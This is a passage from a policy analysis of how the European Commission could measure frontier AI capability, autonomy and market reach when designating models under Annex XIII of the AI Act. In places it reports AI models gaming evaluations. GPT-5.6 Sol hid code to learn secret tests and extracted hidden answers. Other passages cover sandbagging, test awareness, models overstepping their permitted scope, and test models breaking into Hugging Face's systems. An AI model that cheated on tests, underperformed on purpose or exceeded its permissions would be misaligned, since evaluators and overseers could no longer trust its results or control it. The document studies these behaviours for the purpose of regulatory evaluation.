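Nine of the 33 models meet the threshold, including GPT-4o itself. Mistral Large falls short by 0.05 and would have met it with 1.6 more percentage points on GPQA-diamond.

The four benchmarks contribute almost equally once their scores are adjusted, with shares between 23% and 26%. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore offer a simpler version that takes a plain average or lets the regulator set the weights. With a plain average, the same nine models meet the threshold, and GPT-4o leads Mistral Large by about a third of a percentage point. The simpler version would be easier to explain in a decision, and a provider could check it with basic arithmetic.

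The data behind the example are poor. Its makers call it a proof of concept with "many known failures" and say that a real version would have to be much more rigorous. DeepSeek-R1 is near the bottom because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scores 0.733 on MATH-level-5, well above GPT-4o, which is hard to believe. That score may be one of the few missing values that the team filled in statistically. Such errors also affect the other models' results, because the means, spreads and weights come from the whole table.

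The reference model's score also depends on who runs the test. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own benchmarks, gives GPT-4o 0.49 on GPQA-diamond instead of 0.439. Using that figure raises the threshold to about 1.16, which Qwen2.5-72B would no longer meet if its own scores stayed the same. The gap is much larger for o1-preview, 0.50 against 0.717. The Commission would therefore need to run the tests itself on both the candidate and the reference model, with the same settings, rather than rely on published scores.

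### How stable the ranking is

Hobbhahn and colleagues altered their data in three ways and used Kendall's tau to measure how much the ranking changed. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

- **Random noise in the scores.** Noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points gave a tau of 0.97, and 5 points gave 0.91. For 10 points, the report prints two values, 0.72 and 0.82. Only the second is possible for 33 models without ties.
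- **Fewer benchmarks.** Removing one of the four left tau between 0.91 and 0.93. Removing two left it between 0.80 and 0.88.
- **Fewer models.** Removing ten models at random gave an average of 0.99. Even with only three models left to fit the equation, the average was 0.81.

A tau of 0.91 means that about 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models changed order. The report's main text calls this robust enough for all practical purposes, although its annex describes the tests as preliminary. The tests support the claim that the method puts models in roughly the right order, but a designation depends on whether a particular model is above or below the threshold. Noise of 2.5 points on each benchmark typically moves a combined score by about 0.13, more than twice the gap between Mistral Large and GPT-4o. The Commission could state a margin of error and designate only models that exceed the threshold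 by more than that margin.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, raises a more basic objection to combining benchmark scores. In a large set of public leaderboard results, Kearns found that the first component mostly reflects model size, and that the method fits the chosen benchmarks too closely to predict others well. A statistical model that treated size and capability separately better predicted benchmarks left out of the fit. If the combined score only measured size, it would add little to points (a) to (c) of the Annex.

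The example gives some reason to doubt that this is a complete account. Qwen2.5-72B, with 72 billion parameters, outscored Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion. The equation uses only test results, so a small model that does well is not marked down for its size. Kearns's point about prediction is harder to answer, because four tests of academic knowledge, mathematics and short programs may be poor predictors of performance on other work. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept part of this criticism, saying that the method is only as general as its models and benchmarks, that nobody has fully shown what the component means, and that the mix of models and tests keeps changing. They advise the regulator to be ready to replace the method when a better one appears.

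### Screening and deliberate underperformance

Testing every model on everything would waste money, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a screening procedure with illustrative cut-offs. Models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro are excluded. The rest take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only models that pass this second stage take the remaining tests and get a combined score. Of the 33 models, 14 pass the first stage and 11 pass the second, assuming that failing either second-stage test excludes a model. Those 11 include all nine models that reach the GPT-4o bar. DeepSeek-R1 is excluded at the first stage because of its token problem, so a badly run screening test could exclude a model before anyone examined it properly.

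The full procedure needs only ordinary access to the model, which suits Annex XIII because the Commission has weak powers to demand test results before a designation. A provider could still try to keep its model's scores down, which researchers call sandbagging, by training the model to do worse on the chosen tests or by running them in a way that fails to bring out its full abilities.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest several safeguards. The regulator would prescribe exactly how to run each test: no examples in the prompt, written-out reasoning, a fixed setting for randomness and, for three of the four question-and-answer tests, the average of three runs. Providers would not be allowed to train on the test questions to raise or lower their scores, and statistical checks or whistleblowers could expose those who did. The regulator could keep some questions secret. If the regulator got much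 better results than the provider with the same method, the regulator's results would take precedence.

They also expect reputation to help, since customers see a low score as a sign of a weak model. That argument holds for a large drop in performance but not a small one. Few customers would notice a model losing two points on GPQA-diamond, yet two points could keep a model like Qwen2.5-72B close to the threshold or push one like GPT-4o below it. Epoch AI compared laboratories' own GPQA-diamond results with its own and found gaps no larger than the measurement error. For example, Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Epoch AI measured 84.8%, while Mistral reported 48.6% for one of its models and Epoch AI measured 51.3%. This agreement offers little reassurance, because the laboratories published those scores to attract customers, and a provider trying to avoid designation would have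 the opposite incentive.

### What has happened to the basket since

Benchmarks become outdated quickly, and Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the tests, the threshold and the instructions every six months. Several of the tests already have problems.

They judged that HumanEval was probably saturated by May 2025, and in their example o3-mini already scored 95% on MATH-level-5. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists the three best results on 1 September 2026 as 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. Vals AI, an evaluation company, has stopped running the test on new models because it considers it saturated. Under the one-point rule, however, the test is not saturated, because the leaders are still more than four points below 100%. The regulator would have to use its discretion to set a lower ceiling for tests that contain faulty questions. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Updates Frontier Benchmarks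 After Latest Model Releases* (2026) puts the leading models above 89% on MMLU-Pro, but it comes from a trade blog and is a weaker source.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. The most common flaw was a test that rejected correct solutions because they did not match one particular implementation. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set, while Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%. OpenAI also found that the models it tested, which came from three companies including OpenAI, could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, so they had seen them in training.

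Contamination of this kind can distort a designation. A new model is more likely than an older reference model to have been trained on a public test, so it may reach the bar partly by memory. The basket consists of public tests mainly so that providers can assess themselves. Under Annex XIII, the Commission makes the assessment, so it could use private tests, as long as it gave the provider enough information to contest the results.

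The ageing of the benchmarks also affects the threshold. A model with perfect scores on all four would get 4.90. A leading model would now score about 4.3, based on 2026 figures for GPQA-diamond and MMLU-Pro and o3-mini's results for the other two. If the Commission kept the GPT-4o bar of 0.99, the method would flag models far behind the leaders, although Article 3(64) refers to the most advanced models. If it raised the bar to the level of the current leaders, all the models near the top would fall within the last 0.6 of the scale. The three best GPQA-diamond results, for instance, differ by only 0.02 in the combined score.

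New benchmarks would restore the spread of scores, but they would also change the means, spreads and weights. A score of 0.99 on the old basket would not be comparable with one on the new basket, and the Commission would have to test the reference model again, which it could do only while that model was still available. The Commission could therefore keep the same procedure over time, but not the same number. An index that covers many tests would age more gradually. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks used in its capabilities index, which covers 264 models. They include GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and SWE-bench Verified, but one bad test matters much less among 59 than among four. If the Commission used this index, however, it would have to defend a private institute's choices.

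### Four cognitive domains, and what they add on adaptability

None of this measures adaptability. The question-and-answer tests are zero-shot, so they show what a model does without additional training, but not how well it learns. The framework by Burden and colleagues, from the same Joint Research Centre collection, comes closer to measuring it, but is meant to determine whether a model is general-purpose, which is a lower threshold than systemic risk.

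Burden and colleagues start from 14 cognitive abilities and select four domains that they consider most relevant:

- attention and search;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They then use a method called Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe). A language model rates more than 16,000 existing test questions by how much of each ability they require, using detailed scoring guides that human reviewers have checked. The model under test answers the questions, and its level in a domain is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. The calculation for each domain leaves out questions that are harder in another domain so that, for example, a difficult calculation does not lower a model's reading score.

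Averaged across the domains, GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 2.30, GPT-4o 3.90 and o1 5.33. Burden and colleagues tried different cut-offs for general-purpose status and thought that 4.0 matched what experts would intuitively accept. They gave GPT-4o as an example, although its score is just below 4.0. They suggest that passing three of the four domains could be enough. The type of average made little difference, but the cut-off and the number of domains required both changed which models qualified.

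Burden and colleagues reject averaging accuracy across benchmarks because a point on an easy test is not worth the same as a point on a hard one, whereas Hobbhahn and colleagues end up very close to a simple average. For an Annex XIII case, the simple average is easier to defend than it first appears, because both models are scored on the same tests and only the comparison matters. Unlike the difficulty scale, however, it cannot show how capable either model is in absolute terms. The scale also stays useful for longer, since the regulator can replace old questions with harder ones and keep the same levels, but its highest levels are hard to check. Burden and colleagues want to tie the levels to human performance, so that level 3 is a task that one person in a thousand can do, and checking level 5 directly would mean testing about 100,000 people.

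The third domain is conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples and learning from instructions or demonstrations. It is the closest measure in either report to "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". The framework also predicts how a model will do on tasks it has not tried. Its predictions score at least 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Commission could use them, without having to run every task, to estimate what share of a fixed task list a model can handle.

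But that domain still uses fixed questions with fixed answers, which test whether a model can use what an example shows, not how quickly it improves at something new. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that speed of adaptation to new tasks is the obvious metric, because a test of performance alone needs an ever-growing list of tasks. The AI Office could give the candidate and the reference model the same unfamiliar tasks and measure how many examples, or how much fine-tuning, each needs to reach a set standard. Ordinary customer access is enough for counting examples, but fine-tuning a closed model would often require the provider's cooperation.

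## Measuring autonomy, scalability and tool access

Under point (e) of Annex XIII, the European Commission must also consider a model's level of autonomy, its scalability and the tools it has access to. The Act does not define these terms for this purpose. Its definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy" but sets no scale, and it covers finished systems rather than models. In its online FAQ on the Act, the Commission nevertheless says that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. It understands AI agents as programs that take in information from their surroundings and act on it, but describes its thinking on them as preliminary.

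### What the terms could mean

Autonomy could mean how much work a model can finish without help, how rarely a person has to approve its next step, or how readily it goes beyond its instructions. These qualities do not always go together. For example, a coding agent might be able to finish a day's work without help but have to ask before changing each file.

Of the possible meanings of "autonomy", a tendency to overstep instructions fits the Annex worst. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If autonomy meant overstepping, the newer and stronger model would count as less autonomous. A provider could then avoid designation by training its model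 to stay within its instructions, even if the model could do everything the leading models can.

The 0% figure is also uncertain, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for a later release, Zvi considers GPT-6 Astra already highly aware of when it is being tested, and notes that its successor showed more signs of this.

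Point (e) lists autonomy under "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities", which favours treating it as the length of work a model can do unaided. Evaluators also have a developed method for measuring that length.

Scalability could mean serving more users, running more copies in parallel, or getting better results from more computing power when the model is in use. Points (f) and (g) already cover users, so counting them again under scalability would give the same fact extra weight. The other two meanings are more useful because no other point in the Annex covers them.

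Tool access could mean only the tools that a provider supplies, or any tool that a customer can attach. Counting only supplied tools would be too narrow, because a company could sell its model without tools and leave another firm to build the agent. A developer that releases only a model's weights would also supply no tools, although anyone could add them. Counting every attachable tool would be too broad, because almost any model that can write a correctly formatted command can operate software that accepts commands. The Commission's answer refers to the model's "tool use", which suggests a more practical test of how well the model works with a given set of tools.

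| Term | Possible meaning | How to measure it | Who mostly controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Length of unaided work | Success on tasks of known human duration | The model's developer, though the scaffold matters |
| Autonomy | Freedom from approval | Share of actions the settings allow without a person's consent | Provider and customer |
| Autonomy | Tendency to overstep | Share of test runs in which the model leaves its permitted scope | The model's developer |
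| Scalability | More users | Number of accounts and server capacity | Provider |
| Scalability | More parallel copies | Work done by 1, 10 or 100 copies on the same job | Whoever pays for the copies |
| Scalability | More computing at run time | Scores at several spending limits | Whoever pays for the computing |
| Tool access | Tools the provider supplies | A list of those tools | Provider |
| Tool access | Any tool a customer can attach | Scores with and without a fixed set of tools | Customer |

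### Where the model ends and the system begins

The main difficulty, shown in the last column of the table, is that the Commission has to assess a model, but much of the evidence on autonomy and tools concerns the scaffold (the software around the model) and the permissions that people give it. The Act treats a model as a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. According to the Commission's answers, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself a system.

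Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, many of which defined a model only by its relation to a system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

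Under that definition, a web browser, a memory file and a rule requiring human approval are all part of the system. A bare model turns an input into an output and then stops, so it has no tools and hardly any autonomy. If the Commission assessed only bare models, part of point (e) would have no effect, a result EU courts generally avoid when interpreting legislation.

It is better to assess what the model can do inside a suitable scaffold. Recital 111 (European Commission edition) supports this, noting that a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer after its release or when deployers interact with it.

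The choice of scaffold can change the result a great deal. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with a scaffold that rival developers could not use, and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral scaffold. OpenAI also advertises web tasks completed 1.9 times faster than before, but it changed both the model and the scaffold, so the figure does not show how much of the speedup came from the model.

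A provider could therefore argue that the Commission had measured its own scaffold rather than the provider's model. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court used similar reasoning. The court blamed the developers of an app called AlienChat for its obscene output, rather than the underlying model, because it found that the app's components had elicited the output.

The Commission would do best to test the candidate and the reference model in the same scaffold. The scaffold would then affect both scores, and most of the remaining difference would come from the models. Some of that difference could still arise because the scaffold suited one model better, so repeating the test in a second scaffold would be a useful check.

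### How a time horizon works

The best-known measure of unaided work is the time horizon developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It refers to the time people would need for the tasks, not how long the model runs, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). A task that takes a person eight hours counts as eight hours long even if an agent finishes it in 20 minutes.

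The measurement has three steps:

1. Skilled people do the tasks, or experts estimate how long the tasks would take them.
2. The model attempts the same tasks in a scaffold, and evaluators mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. The evaluators fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and find the task length at which that chance is 50%.

In the standard version, the curve follows this equation:

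log-odds of success = β × (log₂ H − log₂ t)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *H* is the 50% horizon and β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. When *t* equals *H*, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%.

METR's February 2026 time-horizon estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 depend heavily on the success rate chosen. The horizon was 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 13.8, or 3.8 doublings. Since 80% success means odds of four to one, β is the natural logarithm of 4 divided by 3.8, or about 0.37. Each doubling of task length therefore cut the odds of success by about 31%. On this curve, the model would succeed at 41% of tasks that take a person 29 hours and fail at about one in five that take a person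 an hour.

Because the curve is so flat, small changes in the success rate cause large changes in the horizon. If evaluators rescored enough attempts to raise the success rate at 14.5 hours from 50% to 60%, the 50% horizon would more than double. METR's estimate fell to about 12 hours after it corrected its method in March, the figure given in Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

Fox also notes that horizons at 80% are shorter but follow the same exponential trend. The 80% figure has two advantages for designation. It is closer to the reliability a user would want before leaving an agent alone, and it falls at task lengths short enough that evaluators have tested many tasks. Its weakness is that a few faulty tasks affect it more when the model should be passing nearly every task.

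### One model, three horizons

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks in June and got three very different results. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

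| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the attempts left several of the most informative long tasks without any data, so the upper end of that interval exceeds five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used other benchmark results, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

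If the Commission had used Claude Opus 4.6 as its reference model, the scoring rule would have determined whether GPT-5.6 Sol looked equal to it or far ahead of it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the 11.3-hour result was roughly level with Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Even under the standard rule, the interval runs from less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon to more than three times that horizon.

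METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure is reasonable, because a model that cheats on a task has not shown that it can do the work. But under Annex XIII, a model that cheats often would get a lower score, which would give its provider a better chance of avoiding designation. The AI Office could reduce this effect by closing the loophole and running the task again.

The Commission would also find cheating harder to detect than METR did. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw written reasoning and to a version without the usual guardrails. Before a designation, the Commission cannot be sure that it has the power to demand either, and a customer's account usually includes neither. METR believes that the wording of the tasks and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the Commission would have to use the same wording for both models.

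### What horizons leave out

Tasks that take people many hours matter most for comparing the leading models, but their durations are the least certain. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its current suite and had estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks the suite contains.

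In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The Commission should not treat a candidate with half the reference model's horizon as "half as autonomous", because the same ratio can represent a small or a large gap in ability.

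A time horizon is also weak evidence of how much supervision a model needs in ordinary work. In a note on the metric's limits, METR (2026) points out that all its tasks are self-contained and none involves repeated exchanges with a person, whereas most human projects lasting months require collaboration. METR therefore sees no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets a manager's usual feedback on a three-year project, or could do the whole job alone.

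Some analysts reject fixed success rates. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's time horizon by the longest tasks on which it is more reliable than the people who did them. Horizons doubled every 1.9 months on that measure, compared with every 6.8 months on the 50% measure over the same period. Human reliability is a sensible standard for deciding whether a model can replace a worker, but the equivalence test compares models with other models.

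METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), relaying a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a reference model chosen in January would have about a tenth of the leading models' horizon by the following January.

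The update also includes work that a program cannot easily grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The design task would not help the Commission distinguish a candidate from the leading models, because every model failed it. The scoring task might, if some models came closer to human performance than others.

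### Parallel copies and computing at run time

The simplest reason to test several copies of a model in parallel is that a test of one copy does not show how likely the group is to succeed. Suppose a model solves a task 20% of the time and a program can check the answer. If ten copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If all ten make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 20%, and if their mistakes only partly overlap, it falls somewhere in between.

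Copies can also divide the work. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a newsletter review based on early access, reports that the model can launch and direct other agents. It gives the model's headline price as less than $6 an hour. At $6 each, 1,000 copies would cost $6,000 an hour. Many companies could pay that for a short time, so the more important limit is how well the copies work together.

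Running more copies of a model also makes rare misbehaviour more likely to occur. If a model overstepped in 1% of runs, ten trials would probably show no cases, but a customer who ran 1,000 copies once each could expect about ten. For its test of overstepping, OpenAI drew on a July 2026 incident in which models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

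That estimate assumes the copies act independently. If they can exchange messages, one copy's actions could influence the others, and the total could be higher or lower than estimated. The AI Office would have to give the same job to different numbers of copies to learn how they behave together and how much more 100 can achieve than ten.

Computing at run time matters even for a single copy, because models often reason at length in writing before they answer, and more computing allows longer reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put the model's 50% horizon without this written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The working week reported for its normal use is 60 to 160 times as long. Differences between the two sets of tasks explain part of that gap, and the model was close to the top of the scale in the test without reasoning. Even so, the Commission could reach very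 different conclusions about the same model depending on how much computing it paid for.

### Pairing capability tests with safety benchmarks

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) suggests that the Commission consider two triggers for designation: high general capability, and harmful tendencies that safety benchmarks reveal. Vanschoren argues that high capability does not always mean high risk, and that a model less capable than the leaders may still give dangerous help with a cyberattack or a weapon. The report belongs to the same Joint Research Centre collection as the proposals on combined scores and cognitive domains.

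To limit cost, testing would have two tiers. In the first, every general-purpose model would take inexpensive capability tests and short tests for manipulation and loss of control, some using simulated conversations. Most models that scored below a minimum and raised no warning signs would need no further testing. In the second, models above the minimum and those meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis would take targeted tests for cyber offence, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

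Vanschoren does not make clear whether a model would need to meet both triggers. The final recommendation refers to a "combination" of capability and harmful tendencies, which suggests both are necessary. Elsewhere, Vanschoren recommends safety benchmarks to catch dangerous models that are not among the most capable, which suggests one would be enough.

Annex XIII fits the stricter version better, because a weak model does not match the most advanced models just by giving harmful answers readily. Being used in a sensitive area does not make a model equivalent to them either, and the Act has separate rules for high-risk systems. Safety results could still help the Commission choose which candidates to examine first.

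The benchmarks are another reason for caution. Vanschoren acknowledges that many are at an early stage and cover few harms, and that some use test questions written by language models, which can be unreliable. The report lists METR's time horizon as a benchmark for loss of control, although it measures capability. If the Commission adopted both triggers, it would have to avoid counting the same long time horizon towards each.

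The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted to help providers meet their duties, covers autonomy and tools more clearly. Vanschoren quotes its third draft, which lists both harmful tendencies and "model affordances/contextual factors" as sources of systemic risk. The latter include access to tools, scalability, release strategies and human oversight. The European Commission points to several passages on autonomous capabilities and agentic use in the final Code's safety and security chapter.

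These passages help providers of models that already have systemic-risk status decide which risks to examine, but they do not bring new models into the upper tier. The third draft does make a useful distinction for designation, because it treats tools and scalability as circumstances that can make a model more dangerous. Annex XIII instead puts them under evaluations of capabilities, so the Commission would have to show how they affect the model's performance.

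### A protocol the AI Office could use

The AI Office could address most of these difficulties by testing the candidate and the reference model side by side, under conditions set in advance. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Setting | What to fix | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | One simple, public scaffold for both models, then each model's best available scaffold as a check | The neutral scaffold allows a fair comparison, and the second run shows whether it held one model back |
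| Tools | A command line, a code interpreter, a web browser and a file for notes, all inside a sealed environment | Both models get the same tools, whatever their providers supply |
| Approval | No human approval during a task | The test measures unaided work, not the provider's default settings |
| Success rate | Results at both 50% and 80%, with 80% carrying more weight | The 80% figure depends less on the longest tasks |
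| Cheating | Count as failure, repair the task and run it again, and publish the result under all three treatments | A scoring rule should not decide the case without anyone noticing |
| Computing | The same spending limit per attempt, at $10 and $100 | The comparison shows whether either model gains more from extra computing |
| Copies | 1, 10 and 100 copies on jobs that several agents can share | The comparison measures scalability separately from the ability of one copy |

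The AI Office could then report autonomy as the candidate's success rate compared with the reference model's at each task length, tool use as the gain from adding the tools, and scalability as the gain from extra copies and computing. The provider could then contest each finding separately, instead of a single score. The AI Office could group tasks into rough bands by the time humans need, such as one to four hours, because a direct comparison of success rates does not require exact times. This would avoid much of the uncertainty about long tasks.

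However, it would need many attempts. If each model tried 31 long tasks once and solved about half, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 13 percentage points, so the scores could differ by 25 points through chance alone. With ten attempts per task, the standard error from variation between attempts would fall to about 4 points, and a gap of 8 points or more would probably be real. A larger set of tasks would also reduce the risk that the selection favoured one model by chance.

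The AI Office could publish the protocol before the first case and invite the provider to propose changes to the scaffold. It could also hire testers, since the Commission mentions in its answers a call for tenders that includes evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. But setting a fixed pass mark for all future models would revive the argument that such a rule belongs in a delegated act.

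A provider could object that success on well-defined, checkable tasks does not show autonomy in real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter task lengths than forecasts from METR's chart imply, and that the gap is growing. This is a serious objection to using horizons to predict when AI will replace workers. It has less force when comparing two models, because the tests may overstate the autonomy of both. The objection would still matter if the candidate's developer had trained it heavily on checkable tasks and the reference model had broader skills. The AI Office could check for this by adding some open-ended tasks graded by humans, though that would cost more.

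Sandbagging is harder to deal with, because a model that recognises a test might underperform even if its provider never trained it to, and the AI Office would see only a low score. Testing through ordinary customer accounts, with tasks that resemble normal work, would make recognition harder but not impossible. For open-weight models, the AI Office could also fine-tune the model on similar tasks and check whether its score rose by more than that training should produce. For closed models, it would often need the provider's help to do this.

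## Measuring market reach

Points (f) and (g) of Annex XIII concern a model's reach. Capability tests cannot measure reach, and the companies that serve the model to customers hold most of the figures. Under point (f), the Commission must presume a high impact on the internal market once the model has been "made available" to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The criterion in point (g) is the number of registered end-users, with no threshold or counting period.

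### What the presumption settles

The presumption in point (f) settles only one of the seven criteria, and Article 51(1)(b) has the Commission decide on designation "having regard to" the whole Annex. The Commission could still find a high market impact for a model with 9,000 business users, for instance because a few of them are very large, but it would have to prove that impact.

An earlier proposal in the negotiations classified systemic-risk models by two thresholds, one for training compute and one for the number of business users. In the adopted law, only the compute threshold leads to classification. This makes it harder to argue that the legislators meant 10,000 business users to be enough for classification.

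### The same number in the Digital Markets Act

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), which regulates "gatekeeper" platforms, also uses a figure of 10,000 business users. The match suggests that the AI Act's drafters borrowed the figure, but they used it to show something different.

| | Digital Markets Act | Annex XIII, points (f) and (g) |
|---|---|---|
| What 10,000 business users helps to establish | The service is an important gateway through which businesses reach end users | The model has a high impact on the internal market |
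| Activity required | Yes, during the year | None stated |
| Number of end users | At least 45 million active each month, as well as the business users | No figure |
| Definition of a business user | Someone who uses the service commercially or professionally in providing goods or services to end users | None |
| Counting rules | A detailed annex | None |

The Digital Markets Act has a separate test for impact on the internal market. It presumes this impact when a company provides the same service in at least three member states and has either annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years or a market value of at least €75 billion. Annex XIII makes the equivalent presumption when a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, even if they are all in one country and spend very little.

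The lack of an activity requirement could matter even more. Suppose 8,000 EU companies have bought access to a model from its developer. A cloud company then adds the model to its catalogue, where another 30,000 registered EU businesses can select it, and 500 of them do. On a literal reading, the model has been made available to 38,000 business users, but only 8,500 have bought access or selected it. The Commission would do better to rely on the 8,500, but it would then have to argue for high impact without the presumption.

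"Business user" can also be read in two ways. For virtual assistants, the Digital Markets Act counts only developers who offered an application or function through the assistant. By analogy, a business user of a model would be a firm that builds on it, and a law firm whose staff ask it questions would not count. This narrower reading fits Article 3(65), which emphasizes risks that spread through the value chain. The broader reading, which counts any business with an account, is closer to the ordinary meaning of "registered business users".

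The AI Office could still borrow most of the Digital Markets Act's counting rules. Under that act, a company counts each user once per period and uses data from signed-in accounts where it has them, because they carry the least risk of duplication. If people also use the service without signing in, the company must add a count based on something like IP addresses. It must explain its method and any risk of over- or under-counting, and the Commission can require a different metric if it doubts the result.

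Adopting such rules in a delegated act would be safer than writing them into the first designation. Because the presumption depends on a number, a provider could otherwise argue, as Meta and TikTok successfully did over their platform fees, that the counting method should have been set in a delegated act.

Companies can also control how many business users they have. The Commission took Meta's Marketplace off its list of gatekeeper services in April 2025, after Meta removed business users and their number fell below 10,000 for 2024. An AI company could similarly limit business accounts to stay under the threshold, though it would lose its best-paying customers.

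### Counting the people who use a model

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a full method for measuring reach. It is in the same Joint Research Centre collection as the proposals on benchmark scores.

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model by giving it inputs and getting responses. Someone who types a question into a chatbot counts, and so does a developer whose program sends requests to the model. Someone who reads an article the model wrote does not count, nor does someone whose email it filters. If such indirect exposure counted, almost every internet user would be within reach of every major model. But the definition misses some important uses. If 50 public offices used a model to help decide a million benefit claims, its reach would be the number of staff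 using it. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that use in critical settings is another way to understand reach, but they leave it out of their method.

Their counts depend on how people get to the model:

- **User interface with registration:** the number of registered users who send the model more than N requests within a period T.
- **User interface without registration:** the number of unique internet addresses that do so. This is noisier, because one person may use several addresses.
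- **Application programming interface (API), the channel through which other software sends requests to a model:** the number of users who make more than N requests within T.

Counting API requests would not show how many customers use a model, since one customer may send millions. Counting API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software, would not show this either, because one customer can create many keys and a key is not tied to a particular model.

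Röttger and colleagues suggest a month for T. They want N to be above one, so that a single try does not count as use, but low enough to include casual users. Every company that makes a model available would report its figures each month, whether or not it developed the model, and the authority would add them up for each model.

Small companies would be exempt, with size judged by how many people use any of a company's general-purpose models, since even a firm with few employees may serve many users. Röttger and colleagues expect a sensible cut-off to be in the thousands of users, which would still leave hundreds of companies reporting. They suggest treating a model's reach as relevant only when it extends to millions of people. They acknowledge that nobody has the data to set either figure, so they would start the reporting several months before setting them.

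The Annex presumes high impact at 10,000 business users. If each of those businesses had ten employees using the model, it would have 100,000 users, far below the level at which Röttger and colleagues would begin to consider reach.

They reject public data as a substitute. Hugging Face downloads, GitHub stars, search volume and press coverage are easy to collect, but they don't show how many people in the EU use a model in a given month, or when that number falls. Closed models have no downloads to count, and a company could easily inflate forum activity. Surveys fail because most people know that they use ChatGPT but not which model answers them, and because monthly surveys with large samples across the member states would be expensive.

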